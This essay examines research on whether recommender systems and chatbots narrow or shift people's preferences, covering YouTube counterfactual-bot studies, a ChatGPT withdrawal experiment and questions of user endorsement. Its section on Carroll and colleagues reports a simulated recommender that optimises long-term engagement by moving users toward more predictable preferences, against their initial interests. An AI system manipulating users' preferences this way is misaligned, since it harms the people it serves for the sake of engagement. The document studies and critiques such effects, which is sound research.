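Counterfactual bots let researchers compare what someone really watched with what she would have watched by following the recommender blindly. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to political content. The researchers chose 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each from a panel that recorded the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. Of these histories, 32 came from people who watched mostly centrist news and 93 from people who watched a lot of far-right news.

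For each history, four bots logged in to separate YouTube accounts and watched the same first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The second always took the top suggestion in the sidebar, the third picked at random from the sidebar's top 30, and the fourth picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage. Hosseinmardi and colleagues repeated this two or three times for most histories, because YouTube can respond differently to identical accounts. They scored each video by the political leaning of its channel and defined a user's preference as

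preference = partisanship of her own videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos

For centrists, the differences between the bots were small. For far-right viewers, the bots that followed recommendations watched more moderate videos than the person had. This gap was about 0.002 to 0.003 wider for each extra far-right video among the first 60. Twenty more would correspond to a gap 0.04 to 0.06 wider, which is substantial because the standard deviation of the scores is 0.08. An additional experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

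The direct comparison between bots is better evidence that recommendations moderate viewing than the positive constant in the regression, which Hosseinmardi and colleagues also take as confirmation. The constant is the predicted gap for someone who watched no centrist, right-wing or far-right videos in the first phase, so it doesn't describe a typical user.

The bots show what happens when someone follows every recommendation, whereas a real user picks from the list. Suppose a user would watch videos with an average partisanship score of 0.05 without YouTube's recommender. Its suggestions average 0.04 but include a few extreme videos she would never have found herself. She picks mostly those, and her average rises to 0.10. The bot's average is 0.04, which is lower than hers, so the recommender appears to moderate her viewing even though she watches more partisan videos than she would without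 it. The real histories also come from people whose tastes YouTube may have been influencing for years. The experiment therefore rules out the idea that blindly following these recommendations pulls far-right viewers further to the right, but it doesn't show how the same people would behave without a recommender.

The set-up also limits the findings, because the bots squeezed months of viewing into two or three days and the results apply only to YouTube after it changed its algorithm in 2019. The study measured partisanship rather than variety, and a bot's videos could be more moderate than a person's but still less varied. But the design would suit a study of narrowing well, because the person's last 60 videos and each bot's last 60 are samples of equal size. A researcher would only have to compare the effective number of categories in each.

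### Estimating changes in preferences

Neither method shows whether a system has changed what people want. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a way to estimate such changes before a platform releases a new recommender. They represent a user's preferences at step t as a list of numbers uₜ and an item as a list xₜ. The item's value to the user is the dot product uₜ · xₜ, calculated as for text embeddings.

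A neural network estimates each user's current preferences from logs of what she saw and chose. A choice model, which the researcher has to assume, turns these estimates into predicted choices. Training adjusts the network until the predictions match the real choices as closely as possible. The researcher can then simulate a new recommender. At each step, the program shows a simulated user a list, predicts her choice, adds it to her history and updates her estimated preferences.

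The last step compares her preferences with those on a baseline path, vₜ. Averaged over many simulated runs, the distance between the two is

D = Σ (uₜ · xₜ − vₜ · xₜ)

The distance is how much more the items a person chose are worth to her now than they would have been if her preferences had followed the baseline path. Suppose a recommender has led her to love horror, and she picks a horror film worth 0.9 to her. If the film would have been worth 0.3 to her on the baseline path, that choice adds 0.6 to the distance.

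Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. The table shows the total value of the items these users chose, judged by three sets of preferences.

| What the recommender maximises | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
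| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second recommender had the highest engagement, but the items it led people to choose would have had negative value to them under their initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that some preferences made users more predictable and therefore easier to engage, which rewarded the recommender for shifting users towards those preferences. The test shows that the method can detect such a shift, but not that any real recommender causes one.

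The method also underestimated the shift when it had to infer preferences from choices. For the second recommender, the true distance from the random-suggestion path was 8.6, but the method estimated 3.5. It still correctly ranked this recommender as worse than the one with the penalty.

The main objection is that nobody observes the baseline path. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare users with people who could consider the whole catalogue and had full control over how their tastes developed. No such people exist, so they define "natural" preference shifts as those that occur under random suggestions. But random suggestions influence people too. In the simulation, they moved users' preferences in the opposite direction from the two unpenalised recommenders, so part of the measured distance comes from movement in the baseline. Using initial preferences instead would count everything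 a person learns as a deviation, and an earlier recommender may already have shaped those preferences. A result that holds for several plausible baselines is more convincing than one that holds only when the baseline is random suggestions.

The assumed choice model creates a similar problem. If people click the top item out of habit, an analyst using a model that ignores position will conclude that they have come to prefer whatever the platform puts there. Carroll and colleagues found that their estimates were robust to some error in the choice model, and that a worse model also predicted choices less well, so poor predictions would be a warning sign. Still, two models can predict the same choices but be based on different explanations of why people make them.

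### Taking the system away

In a withdrawal test, researchers give some people a system for a while, remove it, and compare them with people who never had it. If the variety of their behaviour returns to the comparison group's level, the narrowing probably came from the options the system showed them. If it doesn't return, their habits or preferences may have changed. They may also know about fewer things, or still be using playlists and bookmarks from when they had the system.

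Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, ran such a test with 61 university students. On each of seven days, the students thought of unusual uses for an everyday object and proposed new features for a product. Thirty-one of them, chosen at random, used ChatGPT on days 2 to 6, and nobody used it on days 1 and 7. In a follow-up survey on day 30, the researchers asked everyone for unusual uses for a sponge, again without ChatGPT. The table shows the average cosine similarity between answers about unusual uses.

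| | Never used ChatGPT | Used ChatGPT on days 2–6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.36 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Days 2–6 (average) | 0.37 | 0.51 | +0.13 |
| Day 7 | 0.33 | 0.36 | +0.03 |
| Day 30 | 0.33 | 0.39 | +0.06 |

Most of the convergence disappeared as soon as the students lost access to ChatGPT. It was about a quarter of its original size on day 7 and nearly half on day 30. In the product task, the average difference also dropped immediately, from 0.11 to 0.02, but the follow-up didn't include that task. Liu and colleagues conclude that homogenization persists. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 journal article by the same four researchers, *Creative Scar without Generative AI*, for this finding.

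The evidence that convergence lasts is weaker than the evidence that it occurs during use. The difference doubled during three weeks without the experiment's ChatGPT sessions, which is odd because a habit from five days of use ought to fade. Some students may have kept using chatbots on their own. The day-30 result also relies on a single object, and average similarity in the comparison group ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 depending on the day's task. Liu and colleagues report p ≤ 0.001 for day 30, but they don't explain how the test accounted for each student belonging to many pairs. The groups hardly differed on day 7 on another measure, the spread of answers across a two-dimensional map, although the paper describes the effect as continuing.

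Longer answers are another possible explanation, because longer lists are more likely to include the same obvious ideas. On day 30, former ChatGPT users gave about 5.4 kinds of use each, compared with 4.3 in the other group. Comparing one randomly chosen idea per student would test this explanation.

*Does generative AI make us think alike?*, a systematic review and meta-analysis, also suggests that homogenization may persist after sessions with AI end. A stronger withdrawal test would follow many more people, use several tasks at each follow-up and record any AI use in between. It would also let a randomly chosen part of the treatment group keep using the system, to distinguish the effects of removing it from ordinary change over time.

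Withdrawing the system can also reveal lost ability. Gupta and Shabista (2026), in *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis*, distinguish what AI adds while people use it from the skills they may lose by using it. If people had lost skill, former users would perform worse than people who never had the system. Liu and colleagues found no such deficit after five days of use. On most measures, the two groups' creativity did not differ significantly on day 7. One of the paper's tables shows more novel ideas among former users on day 30 (p = 0.038), although the text reports no difference.

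### Would people stand by the result?

If people's behaviour stays narrow after the system is withdrawn, the system may have left them with a habit or helped them discover what they like. Their choices could look the same in both cases.

Some narrowing can reasonably be counted as a person's own choice. Some people have learned what they like, and a recommender may only have helped them do so faster. Others want to save effort, and may not care whether a routine letter resembles everyone else's. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, people who edited an AI agent's draft finished sooner than people who wrote alone, and independent raters generally gave work done with AI higher marks. Someone who accepts less variety in return for better work and more free time may have made a sensible trade.

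The system may also have shaped people's satisfaction. Carroll and colleagues point out that, by engagement measures, a recommender would be successful even if it completely overwrote its users' preferences, as long as they stayed engaged. Satisfaction surveys have the same weakness, because the system has influenced the people who answer them. In *Individual Gain, Collective Loss*, Mikeda suggests how this might happen with chatbots. She proposes that routine use leads people to put more effort into managing the AI and polishing the text, but gives them little support in judging originality. They could then be pleased with their work without noticing what it lacks. Liu and colleagues' experiment offers little support for this, since ChatGPT users were generally no worse than others at picking their own most novel idea.

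The reply, taken to its limit, would discredit almost every taste, because friends, teachers and parents also shape preferences. Nor is someone's earlier self automatically the better judge. A person who came to like jazz through a recommender has no reason to defer to her earlier dislike of it. More useful questions are whether she knew what the system was doing and could have left it, how she chooses without it, and whether she is better off.

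A platform could test for informed consent by showing a random group of users how their range has changed, comparing it with that of similar people, and offering a broader setting. If few accept, that is some evidence that they endorse the narrower range, but it is weak evidence if the narrower setting is the default, because people often leave settings alone. Suppose 90% of users keep a personalised feed when it is the default, and 85% keep a chronological feed when that is the default. Most of them have not shown a preference for either. Randomising the default, or making everyone choose, would reveal this. Information alone may also have little effect. *Who Do We Blame for the Filter Bubble?* describes an experiment in which showing Twitter users how politically uniform their own networks were had largely no effect on their behaviour. They may have been content with their networks, or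 they may not have known how to change them.

When people can't easily leave a system, their staying is weak evidence that they endorse it. Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested how quickly YouTube adapts when someone's viewing changes. Their bots watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history, then switched to videos from a centrist's. On average, far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 centrist videos, regardless of how long the earlier history was. A few still appeared on the homepage after 90, and recommendations there changed more slowly after the longer history. YouTube's recommendations therefore seem to adapt fairly quickly, but people may find it harder to change what they watch than the bots did, because the bots had no habits to break and always had a list of other videos to watch.

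A platform can check whether people also choose from a narrower range where the system makes no suggestions, such as in search, in their own libraries or on other services. In Spotify's podcast experiment, entropy outside the home screen fell by only 3.31%. People probably haven't adopted the narrower range as their taste if it appears only where the system makes suggestions. If it appears everywhere, it could reflect taste or habit, so a researcher would still have to ask people about their choices.

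Researchers should measure people's welfare as well as the variety of their behaviour, and the welfare measure should not come from the system's own engagement data. They could use independent ratings of people's work, the time people saved, or people's answers some weeks later about whether they regret their choices. If narrowing goes with lower welfare, as it did among the worst-served users in Chaney and colleagues' simulation, the claim that people endorse the narrowing becomes much harder to defend.

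People can endorse a narrower range for themselves, but convergence also affects others. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, ideas from AI improved individual stories but made them more alike. Each writer could reasonably be happy with her own story, since she didn't see how much it resembled the others, but readers would have fewer kinds of story to choose from. A researcher could show the writers a sample of one another's stories before asking whether they would use the AI again.
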